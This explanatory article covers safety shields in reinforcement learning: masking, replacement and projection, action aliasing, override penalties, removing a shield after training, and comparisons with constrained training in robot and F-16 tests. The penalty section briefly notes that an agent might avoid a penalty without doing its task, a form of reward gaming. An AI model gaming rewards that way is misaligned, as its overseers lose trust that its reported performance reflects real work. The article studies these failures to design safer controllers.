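Masking is difficult with continuous actions because the policy can't choose from a list. The researchers instead scaled the full range of actions down to the safe range. If the controls run from −1 to 1 and only values between −0.4 and 0.4 are safe, a proposal of 0.5 becomes 0.2. This requires the safe range to have the same centre as the full range, so the shield may have to exclude some safe actions. The replacement shield picked a safe action at random, and the researchers also tried a version with a fallback controller.

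Every shield prevented all violations. On the pendulum, nearly all the shielded policies ended up performing about equally well, so the quadrotor task is more informative. The table shows the average reward of the finished quadrotor policies when the proposed action got the credit without a penalty. Values closer to zero are better, and the brackets show how often the shield changed the action:

| Algorithm | Masking | Random replacement | Projection |
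|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.43 | −0.39 (23%) | −0.31 (47%) |
| PPO, list of actions | −0.25 | −0.13 (2%) | −0.34 (46%) |
| TD3 | −0.16 | −0.19 (12%) | −0.25 (26%) |
| Deep Q-learning | −0.15 | −0.05 (0%) | −0.09 (12%) |

Replacement did best on average but not with every algorithm. It also led to fewer overrides than projection in every row. With SAC, the shield changed 5% of actions under replacement and 52% under projection.

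Random replacement may reduce overrides because an overridden proposal earns less on average than the best safe action. If three safe actions earn rewards of 1, 2 and 3, an unsafe proposal replaced by one of them at random earns 2 on average, while proposing the best one earns 3. If a projection shield always replaced the unsafe proposal with the action worth 3, changing the proposal would not increase the reward.

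Projection also had practical problems. It moves unsafe actions to the edge of the safe range, which often leaves few safe actions at the next step. Small numerical errors sometimes left the solver without a solution. Krasowski and colleagues therefore don't recommend projection unless the designer already has a control barrier function or a predictive filter. They found that combining a fallback controller with a penalty was easy to implement and among the best methods.

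The next table shows how the choice of record affected the same quadrotor task with random replacement:

| What the algorithm records | PPO, continuous actions | PPO, list of actions | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proposed action | −0.39 (23%) | −0.13 (2%) | −0.19 (12%) |
| The executed action | −0.43 (86%) | −0.42 (82%) | −0.18 (7%) |
| The proposed action, with a penalty | −0.28 (10%) | −0.11 (0%) | −0.21 (13%) |
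| Both, with a penalty | −0.36 (41%) | −0.38 (32%) | −0.21 (6%) |

Crediting the executed action clearly failed with PPO, as the shield still had to change more than 80% of the trained policies' actions. TD3, which can learn from other policies' actions, did about equally well with all four methods. Averaged over the five algorithms, the penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest overrides with both replacement and projection, and a constant penalty was enough.

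Penalties suit these tasks because the safe region surrounds the point where the machine is supposed to stay, so an action that avoids an override usually helps with the task as well. But in Alshiekh and colleagues' larger gridworld, agents with a penalty settled on a worse route. Krasowski and colleagues warn that a penalty could fail altogether in other environments, for example if the agent finds a way to avoid the penalty without doing the task.

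### Why projection can stop the policy from improving

Projection causes a more basic problem, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) calls action aliasing. Projection maps many unsafe proposals to the same safe action, so they all earn the same reward.

Suppose a robot may drive at up to 1 metre per second, but 0.6 would be best for its task. If it drives at speed v, its reward is −(v − 0.6)². With a projection shield, different proposals have the following results:

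| Proposed speed | Executed speed | Reward | Change in reward per unit of proposed speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.09 | −0.6 |
| 1.4 | 1.0 | −0.16 | 0 |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | −0.16 | 0 |

Many algorithms for continuous actions improve the policy by following the slope in the last column. At 0.9, the slope is negative, so the policy learns to slow down. At 1.4, the slope is zero because a small change to the proposal doesn't change the reward. The robot would get more reward at 0.6, but the policy has no signal to move it there.

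If the action has several components, the learning signal disappears only in the direction the shield moves the action. A robot whose speed is too high can still learn to steer better if the limit applies only to speed. When several limits apply at once, the signal can disappear in more directions, and at a corner of the safe range it can disappear completely.

### Part of the environment or part of the policy

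A designer can connect a projection shield to the learning algorithm in two ways. The simpler way is to treat the shield as part of the environment. The critic then learns how much reward each proposed action brings, even when the shield changes the action before it is executed, so the learning algorithm needs no changes.

The alternative is to treat the shield as the last layer of the policy. The critic then evaluates only executed actions, and the algorithm calculates how a change to the proposal would change the executed action:

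slope for the proposal = (slope for the executed action) × (change in executed action per unit of proposal)

This gives the algorithm exact information about what the shield does. But in the example, the second factor is zero for every proposal above 1 metre per second, so the product is zero however good the critic is. When the shield is part of the environment, the slope is zero only if the critic is perfect, and a real critic's errors can happen to push the policy back towards the safe range.

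Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable reward is the same whether the projection is treated as part of the policy or part of the environment, because the same proposed actions lead to the same states and rewards either way. They also prove that the two arrangements produce identical updates for algorithms such as A2C, which sample actions from a learned distribution and use a critic that evaluates states rather than actions. The choice matters for algorithms such as TD3, whose policies output a single action and improve by following the critic's gradient.

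There are three main remedies for action aliasing:

- If the shield is part of the environment, the designer can subtract a penalty of w·‖a − a′‖² from the reward, where a is the proposal, a′ the executed action and w a weight. In the example, with w = 1, a proposal of 1.4 has a slope of −0.8 instead of 0, so the policy learns to propose lower speeds.
- If the shield is part of the policy, the designer can add the same distance directly to the quantity that training minimises. This distance loss considers only the current step and can push a proposal no further than the edge of the safe range.
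- Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that predicts the total of all future penalties. It can also steer the policy away from safe actions that tend to lead to overrides later.

They tested these remedies on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task with three obstacles, and a building where the agent controls a battery and a heat pump. Each result comes from seven training runs. The table gives the average total reward for TD3, with the average number of overrides per test episode in brackets. For each remedy, it uses the weight with the highest average reward out of four:

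| Task | Environment, no remedy | Environment, reward penalty | Policy, no remedy | Policy, distance loss | Policy, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 (0) | −13.2 (0) | −10.5 (4) | −8.1 (1) | −7.5 (17) |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 (194) | −42.8 (46) | −66.3 (200) | −49.3 (193) | −44.3 (135) |
| Navigation | −34.2 (84) | −32.7 (80) | −51.3 (82) | −26.1 (44) | −31.0 (43) |
| Building | −16.1 (17) | −18.7 (3) | −26.5 (23) | −13.6 (16) | −12.6 (12) |

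Without a remedy, making the shield part of the policy gave worse results on every task except the pendulum, partly because several training runs never converged. Both remedies for that arrangement improved results on all four tasks, and in statistical tests at least one of them always matched or beat the reward penalty. However, results varied widely between runs, and picking the best of four weights after the fact makes all three remedies look better than they are.

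Making the shield part of the policy also slows training, because the algorithm has to differentiate through the projection at every update. Training took 3.5 to 12.5 times as long as with the shield in the environment. The reward penalty added almost no time. It seems sensible to start with the shield in the environment and move it into the policy only if the extra reward is worth the computing time.

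Penalties don't always help. In the navigation task, they made the A2C policy worse at its task and more reliant on the shield. Without a penalty, A2C scored −19.5 with 57 overrides per episode. It scored −22.0 with 66 overrides at the smallest penalty weight, and −56.1 with 100 at the largest. An obstacle always lies between the robot and its goal, so the best safe route runs close to the obstacle, where overrides are likely. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the poor results to the difficulty of balancing performance against safety in this task.

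### When learning still converges

Some learning algorithms are proven to eventually find the best policy in an ordinary Markov decision process. Alshiekh and colleagues show that these proofs still apply with a shield, because the environment and the shield together form another ordinary Markov decision process, whose states combine those of the environment and the shield.

This argument depends on two conditions. First, the way the shield responds to a given situation must not change over time. It may choose a replacement action at random, as long as the probabilities stay fixed. Second, the agent must be able to observe the shield's state, as in the water tank example. The agent needs no extra information if the current observation already determines that state, as with a rule against entering certain squares.

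A shield that updates its model during training, such as Brorholt and colleagues' adaptive shield, does not meet the first condition. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* argues that the agent can still approach the optimal reward as the shield's model improves, because the shield restricts the agent as little as its current data allow.

Learning under a shield converges to the best policy that the shield allows. If the shield blocks a safe action that the best safe policy needs, more training can't recover the lost reward. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that no reward is lost if the shield is permissive enough.

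An override penalty can also change which policy is best. Suppose one route earns a reward of 6 but triggers ten overrides, and another earns 5 with none. With a penalty of 0.2 per override, the first route is worth 4, so the agent learns to take the second. Both routes are safe with the shield on, so the designer gives up reward to get fewer overrides.

These proofs don't apply to most neural networks, which can get stuck far from the best policy. On Markgraf and colleagues' pendulum task, A2C scored −177 and needed 170 overrides per episode without a remedy, but scored −25 and needed fewer than one with a reward penalty.

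### Can the shield come off?

A policy that trains behind a shield never experiences the consequences of its unsafe proposals. *CBF-RL* (2025) objects that such a policy "may never internalize the constraint", so the shield has to stay on after training. In the two-action example, if the reward is credited to the proposed action without a penalty, the policy learns to value going straight at the pillar as highly as turning.

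The experiments support this objection. On Markgraf and colleagues' quadrotor task, without a remedy, the shield changed the TD3 policy's action about 194 times per episode, apparently at nearly every step. The shield may be overcautious and some corrections may be tiny, so an override doesn't prove that an accident would have followed. But when a policy is constantly corrected, its flights don't show that it can fly safely without the shield. When Carr and colleagues abruptly switched off their shield, violations returned.

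One response is to train the policy so that it rarely needs the shield. *CBF-RL* corrects unsafe actions during training and adds a safety term to the reward. A humanoid robot trained this way then climbed stairs without a shield. *HULK* (2026) uses a similar method for humanoids that have to exert force while they move. Its simulator executes the corrected action, but the algorithm credits the original proposal and adds a reward term proportional to

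exp(−‖a − a′‖² / σ²) − 1

where σ is 0.5 radians. The term is 0 if the shield changes nothing, about −0.04 for a correction of 0.1 radians, and about −0.63 for one of 0.5 radians. It can never fall below −1, so a single huge correction can't dominate training. A second term penalises violations of the barrier condition itself.

*HULK* removes both the shield and the extra reward after training, and states that the resulting policy no longer has the shield's theoretical guarantee. A low override count doesn't guarantee that a policy is safe without the shield either. Krasowski and colleagues' best PPO policies needed almost no corrections in 30 test episodes, but that doesn't rule out an unsafe action in a state the tests never reached.

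The other response is to keep the shield and train the policy to work well with it. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) does this with a predictive safety filter and evaluates the policy and filter together. Markgraf and colleagues report that its tests on a real quadrotor also gave better results with penalties proportional to the size of the correction. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (2026) takes a policy that has already learned to control a humanoid and adapts it to a shield already in use.

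It is better to keep the shield whenever the machine can run it fast enough, since only the shield provides a guarantee. Penalties are still useful with a shield because they can reduce overrides, which can make movement smoother. If the shield is too slow or needs too much computation to keep, *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) suggests using it early in training and lifting it gradually as the policy learns to respect the constraints. In Carr and colleagues' experiments, gradual removal worked far better than abrupt removal but did not eliminate violations.

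## Overriding compared with constrained training

A shield that prevents every violation may still be a poor choice if constrained training is nearly as safe and earns much more reward. Most of the large benchmark comparisons included no shields, so they don't show which approach is better. Goodall and Belardinelli tested both on the same tasks. Their shields had a better safety record, but the constrained methods earned more reward on some tasks and less on others. Theory gives a clearer answer about how much reward an agent must give up to use a shield.

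### A shield that costs no reward

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, by Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, compares two problems. In the first, the agent must maximize reward while keeping the probability of ever reaching a failure state at zero, so it has no cost budget. In the second, the agent may propose any action a in state s, and a shield φ maps it to φ(s, a) before the machine acts.

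The theorem requires a perfect shield. In every state of the safe set, such a shield has two properties:

- φ(s, a) is always safe, meaning that the machine is certain to remain in the safe set.
- If a is already safe, φ(s, a) = a.

The shield that Hsu and colleagues call least-restrictive keeps the machine in the safe set throughout training, whatever the learning algorithm does. The algorithm's convergence proofs still hold, as they do with Alshiekh and colleagues' shields. If a policy's reward is within ε of the best possible under the shield, the policy and shield together earn a reward within ε of that of the best policy that never fails.

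The proof of this last claim compares the equations for V(s), the highest total reward the agent can expect from state s. Under the shield, the equation is

V(s) = max over all actions a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ·E[V(next state)] }

and for an agent that may choose only safe actions it is

V(s) = max over safe actions a of { r(s, a) + γ·E[V(next state)] }

Because of the two properties, the shield can output every safe action and no unsafe ones. Both maxima are therefore over the same actions, so the equations are identical. When rewards are bounded and the discount γ is below 1, the equation has only one solution, so the best achievable rewards are equal.

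Suppose a robot near a pillar can brake, drive slowly or drive fast. Braking leads to a total reward of 1 and driving slowly to 4, while driving fast makes a crash unavoidable. If the shield replaces driving fast with braking, proposing to drive fast also earns 1, so the agent learns to drive slowly. The low reward for braking doesn't matter in the long run because the agent stops proposing to drive fast. If the shield also replaces driving slowly with braking, every proposal earns 1, and further training can't raise the reward to 4.

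The theorem's standard of comparison is a policy that never fails, but a policy with a cost budget of 25 may get more reward by using that budget. The theorem also concerns the reward at the end of learning, not how quickly the agent reaches it.

### Where practical shields break the conditions

The theorem assumes that every episode starts in the safe set and that neither the environment nor the shield changes. It therefore doesn't cover tasks with unavoidable risk or shields that update during training.

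A perfect shield is the hardest condition to meet because it requires the exact boundary of the safe set. Oh and colleagues note that exact computation doesn't scale beyond about six continuous state variables, whereas their benchmark agents observe 40 or 72 numbers. Approximating the boundary with a neural network puts both safety and reward at risk, while a shield with a single fallback controller can keep its safety guarantee but still lose reward.

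*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured these losses on a problem simple enough to solve exactly. An object on a line must stay within 1 unit of the centre, but the reward pulls it towards points 2 units away. The method, also called FAITH, trains a safety critic and a network that corrects the policy's actions, and the policy learns with those corrections in place.

| Controller | Reward | Safe episodes |
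|---|---|---|
| Exact optimal controller | −219.37 | 100% |
| PPO trained with an exact barrier function | −219.40 | 100% |
| FAITH, with a learned shield | −220.64 | 100% |
| FAITH, but with a policy that didn't train through the shield | −230.45 | 97.5% |
| PPO trained with a cautious barrier function from a simplified model | −241.39 | 99.95% |

The exact barrier function barely reduced performance, as the theorem predicts, and the learned shield reduced it only a little. Adding the shield to a policy that had not trained with it reduced performance by about nine times FAITH's own shortfall. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also uses the same shield in training and deployment, so that its policies learn tactics that avoid needless overrides.

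### Car robots in Safety-Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested the theorem on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks with the Car robot. In their version of Goal, the robot drives to a fixed spot inside a square wall and must not hit the wall or any of four fixed pillars. Circle has its usual objective, with a wall as the boundary. A violation ends the episode.

Two shields were built from a fallback policy and a safety value, both first trained with reinforcement learning. The value-based shield relies on the learned value alone. The simulation-based shield works like model predictive shielding: it looks ahead up to 100 steps and requires the car to end at a standstill. A stationary car remains safe in these tasks, so this shield is valid even if the fallback policy is imperfect.

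The researchers trained SAC with each shield, SAC without one, and CPO. They used five seeds and compared the methods after 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle:

| Method | Violations in training | Reward on Goal | Reward on Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with simulation-based shield | None on either task | About the same as plain SAC | Clearly the highest |
| SAC with value-based shield | Some, but fewer than the unshielded methods | About the same as plain SAC | About the same as plain SAC |
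| SAC alone | Most on Circle | High | Moderate |
| CPO | Most on Goal | Much lower | Almost none |

The comparison of SAC with and without a shield is the most informative because both versions use the same learning algorithm. It supports the claim that a shield need not reduce reward. On Circle, the simulation-based shield also sped up learning, probably because it kept the robot from wasting time on attempts that ended at the wall.

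The low scores for CPO are much weaker evidence against constrained training. CPO needs fresh data for every update, so 100,000 steps is a short run for it. Its network also had 64 units per layer, compared with 256 for the others. When CPO trained until it converged, it matched the other methods on Goal. On Circle, it matched plain SAC but still earned less than SAC with the simulation-based shield.

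Zhang and colleagues compared FAITH with three other ways of training safety into the policy on the standard Circle task with Car: a fixed penalty, an adaptive penalty weight, and alternating updates for reward and safety. Over three seeds, FAITH had no violations and an average reward of 19.2, while every other method had some violations. Without training through the shield, FAITH's reward fell to 9.0 and 1.6% of episodes were unsafe. When they replaced FAITH's correction network with a search over 1,025 sampled actions, each decision took 18 times as long and about 3% of episodes were unsafe.

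### Changing course before an emergency stop

Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built a shield for Safety Gym's Point robot. Each of the policy's actions lasts several control steps. At every control step, the shield checks whether the robot can still brake safely to a standstill wherever the obstacles might move. If it can't, the shield carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check.

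The researchers trained agents on two levels each of Goal and Button, with ten seeds and 2 million steps per run. On Goal, the shielded agents never violated a constraint. On Button, they never hit an obstacle or a gremlin, but they pressed wrong buttons. The shield ignored the buttons because a correct button can become a wrong one at the moment of contact, so even a stationary robot may be in violation. Adding PID-Lagrangian training to the shield greatly reduced these wrong presses. It makes sense to leave wrong presses to training, since they are less serious than collisions and much harder to shield against.

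Emergency braking is safe but abrupt, and the robot then has to start moving again. A fixed penalty for each emergency stop proved hard to tune. At 0.01 it had no effect, and at 0.1 the agent avoided the shield at almost any cost to its reward. Thumm and colleagues instead check the whole action in advance, followed by a braking manoeuvre, and change the action if it might lead to an emergency stop. There are two versions:

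- **Proactive replacement** tries random actions until one passes the check.
- **Proactive projection** looks for the farthest safe point on the line towards the place where the original action would have taken the robot.

If neither finds a suitable action, the robot receives a neutral command. The emergency shield remains active throughout, so these changes can't make the robot less safe.

In Safety Gym, projection greatly reduced emergency stops and lowered reward only slightly. Replacement helped less because random sampling often found no acceptable action. The second test used a simulated six-joint robot arm that had to reach a target near a person, whose movements came from recordings. With the shield alone, PPO caused an emergency stop in 2.5% of steps, and in up to 7.5% early in training. Projection and replacement both reduced the rate from 2.5% to about 0.25%, or from ten stops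 to one in a 400-step episode. Replacement did not lower reward here, and projection lowered it slightly. PID-Lagrangian training with a constraint on emergency stops never found a policy that both performed well and caused few stops, even after extensive tuning.

The early changes are overrides too, so the tenfold reduction applies to emergency stops, not to the total number of times the robot departed from its policy. Thumm and colleagues also ran the agents on a real arm. A video shows smoother movement with the proactive methods, but this demonstration provides no violation rate.

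### What a fair comparison would equalise

A lidar can miss an obstacle behind another, so Thumm and colleagues gave their shield the exact position of every obstacle. They argue that the comparison is still fair because the policy itself received only lidar readings, as the unshielded agents did. That makes the policies comparable, but the shielded robot as a whole still had information that the constrained robots lacked.

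| Comparison | Extra information or data for the shield | What the constrained learners had |
|---|---|---|
| Thumm and colleagues | Exact obstacle positions, equations of motion, a braking controller | Sensor readings, reward and cost |
| Oh and colleagues | A distance-based safety margin, 2 million steps of safety training, simulated look-ahead | Sensor readings, reward, and a cost or an early end to the episode |
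| Zhang and colleagues, on Circle | Data from a backup policy | The same graded measure of harm as the shield |

An experiment could give the constrained agent and the shield the same information, either by adding exact obstacle positions to the agent's inputs or by restricting the shield to lidar and widening its margins to allow for hidden obstacles. A constrained agent with better inputs would still have no guarantee, but it might have far fewer violations than the agents in these tests.

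Comparisons should also use similar amounts of training. On Goal, Oh and colleagues' shielded agent trained for 2 million steps to learn safety and 100,000 to learn the task, 21 times the 100,000 steps the unshielded agents had taken when they were compared. The reported zero violations cover only the task training. The safety training presumably included many simulated crashes, since the safety value has to be trained to identify which states lead to one. However, the same shield can be reused for other tasks with the same robot and obstacles. Over ten tasks, training would average 300,000 steps per task, three times as many as the unshielded agents used.

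Both methods should also have the same goal. A constrained agent with a cost budget of 25 satisfies its constraint when it incurs a cost of 24. Comparing it with a shield on the number of violation-free episodes is therefore fair only if its budget is close to zero, as in Wagner and colleagues' experiments. Both methods should use the same learning algorithm and network size, and receive a similar amount of tuning.

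These controls matter for judging which idea is better in principle. In practice, the shield's ability to use a model of the robot is an advantage for an engineer who has a reliable one. If the engineer has no such model, a score that depended on one is of little help.

### Humanoids on two legs

Zhang and colleagues tested FAITH on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. The robot had to keep every part of its body out of protected zones that stood for people. In one task it only had to walk. In the other, it also received a push at the start of each episode. Each result covers 4,096 episodes:

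| Controller | Walking: safe episodes | Walking: reward | Pushed: safe episodes | Pushed: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 80.4% | 2,428 | 21.5% | 123 |
| Barrier function, most cautious setting | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.5% | 116 |
| Barrier function, less cautious setting | 99.7% | 2,362 | 78.6% | 117 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.5% | 80 |

In the walking task, FAITH had about two unsafe episodes and kept 97% of the unshielded reward. After a push, it was only one percentage point safer than the most cautious barrier function, a difference that could be due to chance. It also earned much less reward, partly because the robot sometimes sacrificed its balance and fell away from the protected zone. The researchers counted only entry into the zone as a violation, so a fall was acceptable.

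This behaviour comes from how the correction network handles states with no safe action. It minimises

‖a′ − a‖² + λ·max(0, predicted harm + margin)

where a is the proposed action, a′ is the executed one and λ is a large weight. If every action has some predicted harm, the second term dominates and the network looks for the least harmful one. The researchers prove that an exact minimiser's predicted harm exceeds the lowest possible by at most D²/λ, where D is the greatest distance between two actions. With D = 2 and λ = 100, the excess is at most 0.04. The bound doesn't cover errors in the prediction itself.

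A physical G1 regained its balance after a light push and fell away from a row of boxes after a strong one. Zhang and colleagues present these trials as demonstrations, without violation rates. They omitted constrained training from the humanoid comparison because it performed poorly, but it has done better elsewhere on the same model of robot. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that, in a squatting task, its constrained method was safer than PPO-Lagrangian at a similar reward, and that a simple penalty with the right weight did about as well.

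*Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, a master's thesis by Li (2026), reports hardware results with counts. A simple controller directed a G1 humanoid robot straight towards a goal, with a bin close to its path, and a latent safety filter could replace the controller's speed and turning commands. Li tested each filter in the same ten layouts, first after training in simulation and then after further training on 157 recordings of the real robot under remote control.

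| Sensors used by the filter | Collisions before further training | Collisions afterwards | Goals reached safely afterwards | Steps overridden afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10 of 10 | Not applicable | 0 of 10 | None |
| Camera | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 42.5% |
| Lidar | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 39.1% |
| Both | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 31.5% |

The filters clearly helped, but ten runs can't establish a low collision rate. One collision in ten is compatible with a true rate as high as 45%. The original controller also had no obstacle avoidance, so a policy trained with constraints would have been a much stronger baseline. The physical trials can't measure false alarms because every layout had a bin in the way. In simulated rooms with no obstacles, the filtered robot followed nearly the same path as the unfiltered one.

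### A robot hand over 13 hours

The robot-hand experiment by Chuang and colleagues is much larger. The physical hand attempted 4,800 target positions in 96 runs of 50, with four objects and six wrist orientations, or 1,200 attempts for each combination of sensor and shield setting. With motion capture, drops fell from 16 without the shield to 4 with it. If the shield had no effect and drops were independent, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. The hand also reached more targets before its first drop, an average of 42.9 instead of 31.8.

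With only the wrist camera, the benefit depended on the object. Wineglass drops decreased from 51 to 40, while drops of the other three objects decreased from 37 to 6. Since the shield corrects nearly every action, the number of overrides isn't a useful measure. The typical correction was between 7% and 15% of the largest possible action.

In simulation, Chuang and colleagues also compared this design with a shield that switches fully to a fallback policy. The hand dropped a rubber duck in 9.1% of attempts without a shield, 8.2% with the switching shield and 4.5% with the small corrections. The share of targets reached was also 12 percentage points lower with the switching shield. Many drops follow a barely visible change in finger movement, so a switching shield has little warning.

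The shield was less useful in tasks very different from those it was trained on. When a robot arm had to pick up a toy duck and set it upright, the hand succeeded in 7 of 10 trials without the shield and 3 of 10 with it. In another test, the arm swung around while the hand held a lightbulb or a duck. The object stayed in the hand in 38 of 40 trials with the shield and 32 of 40 without it, but in three of the trials with the shield, it stopped the lightbulb from turning as commanded.

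Chuang and colleagues chose a shield over a larger penalty for drops partly because changing the penalty means retraining the policy, which takes 28 to 42 hours per object. The shield trains in about four hours.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

Auto GCAS, the system that pulls F-16s out of dives, has a longer record outside the laboratory than any of these robots. Because it protects aircraft from human pilots' mistakes, its record is evidence about overriding but not about learned policies.

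Before Auto GCAS, the F-16 had six warning systems. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, these often warned pilots too early, and some pilots ignored them or switched them off. The accident rate per flight hour did not change. A warning is also useless to an unconscious pilot. The team behind Auto GCAS therefore decided it had to take control by itself and avoid nuisance activations.

Air Combat Command reports no failures in 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 test flights, in a programme that ended in autumn 2010. If those recoveries were independent and typical of real emergencies, the true failure rate would be below about 0.2% with 95% confidence. In Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*, test staff say that later adjustments to the predicted flight paths, recovery manoeuvres and altitude margins extended protection and reduced nuisance activations.

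The system entered service in 2014, and by 2016 it was on more than 600 F-16s and had four confirmed rescues. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* gives a later total of 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved. These are strong results for a shield whose designers knew the aircraft's motion well and had to prevent only one danger. Rescue counts don't show how often the system took over needlessly or failed to prevent a crash.

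### Learned pilots in a real fighter

The X-62A VISTA is a modified two-seat F-16 that can fly under the control of learned policies. Edwards Air Force Base's *DOD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* records 12 such test flights between 1 and 16 December 2022. Three companies and a university laboratory supplied the policies, according to Space War. The programme later staged dogfights against human-piloted F-16s. Edwards Air Force Base reports 21 test flights in total and a closest distance of 2,000 feet, at 1,200 miles per hour.

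The tests used several safeguards. The Air Current describes an automatic system of "safety trips", in use since the late 1990s, that monitors more than 200 limits on the aircraft. The upgrade that let the aircraft run learned policies left this system unchanged, which is the main attraction of the Simplex approach. The tests also had rules for breaking off an engagement, and *Autonomy for the World*, by Shield AI, one of the participating companies, mentions a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet. Safety pilots on board could also disconnect the policy.

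Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* reports that the pilots never had to disengage the AI during the dogfights. That is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if all 21 flights had included dogfights, a record of no disconnections would be compatible with a true rate of up to 13% per flight. The record also doesn't show how often the automatic trips intervened. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) reports that when Lockheed Martin tested missile-evasion software on the same aircraft in 2026, test pilots were still on board to disengage it.
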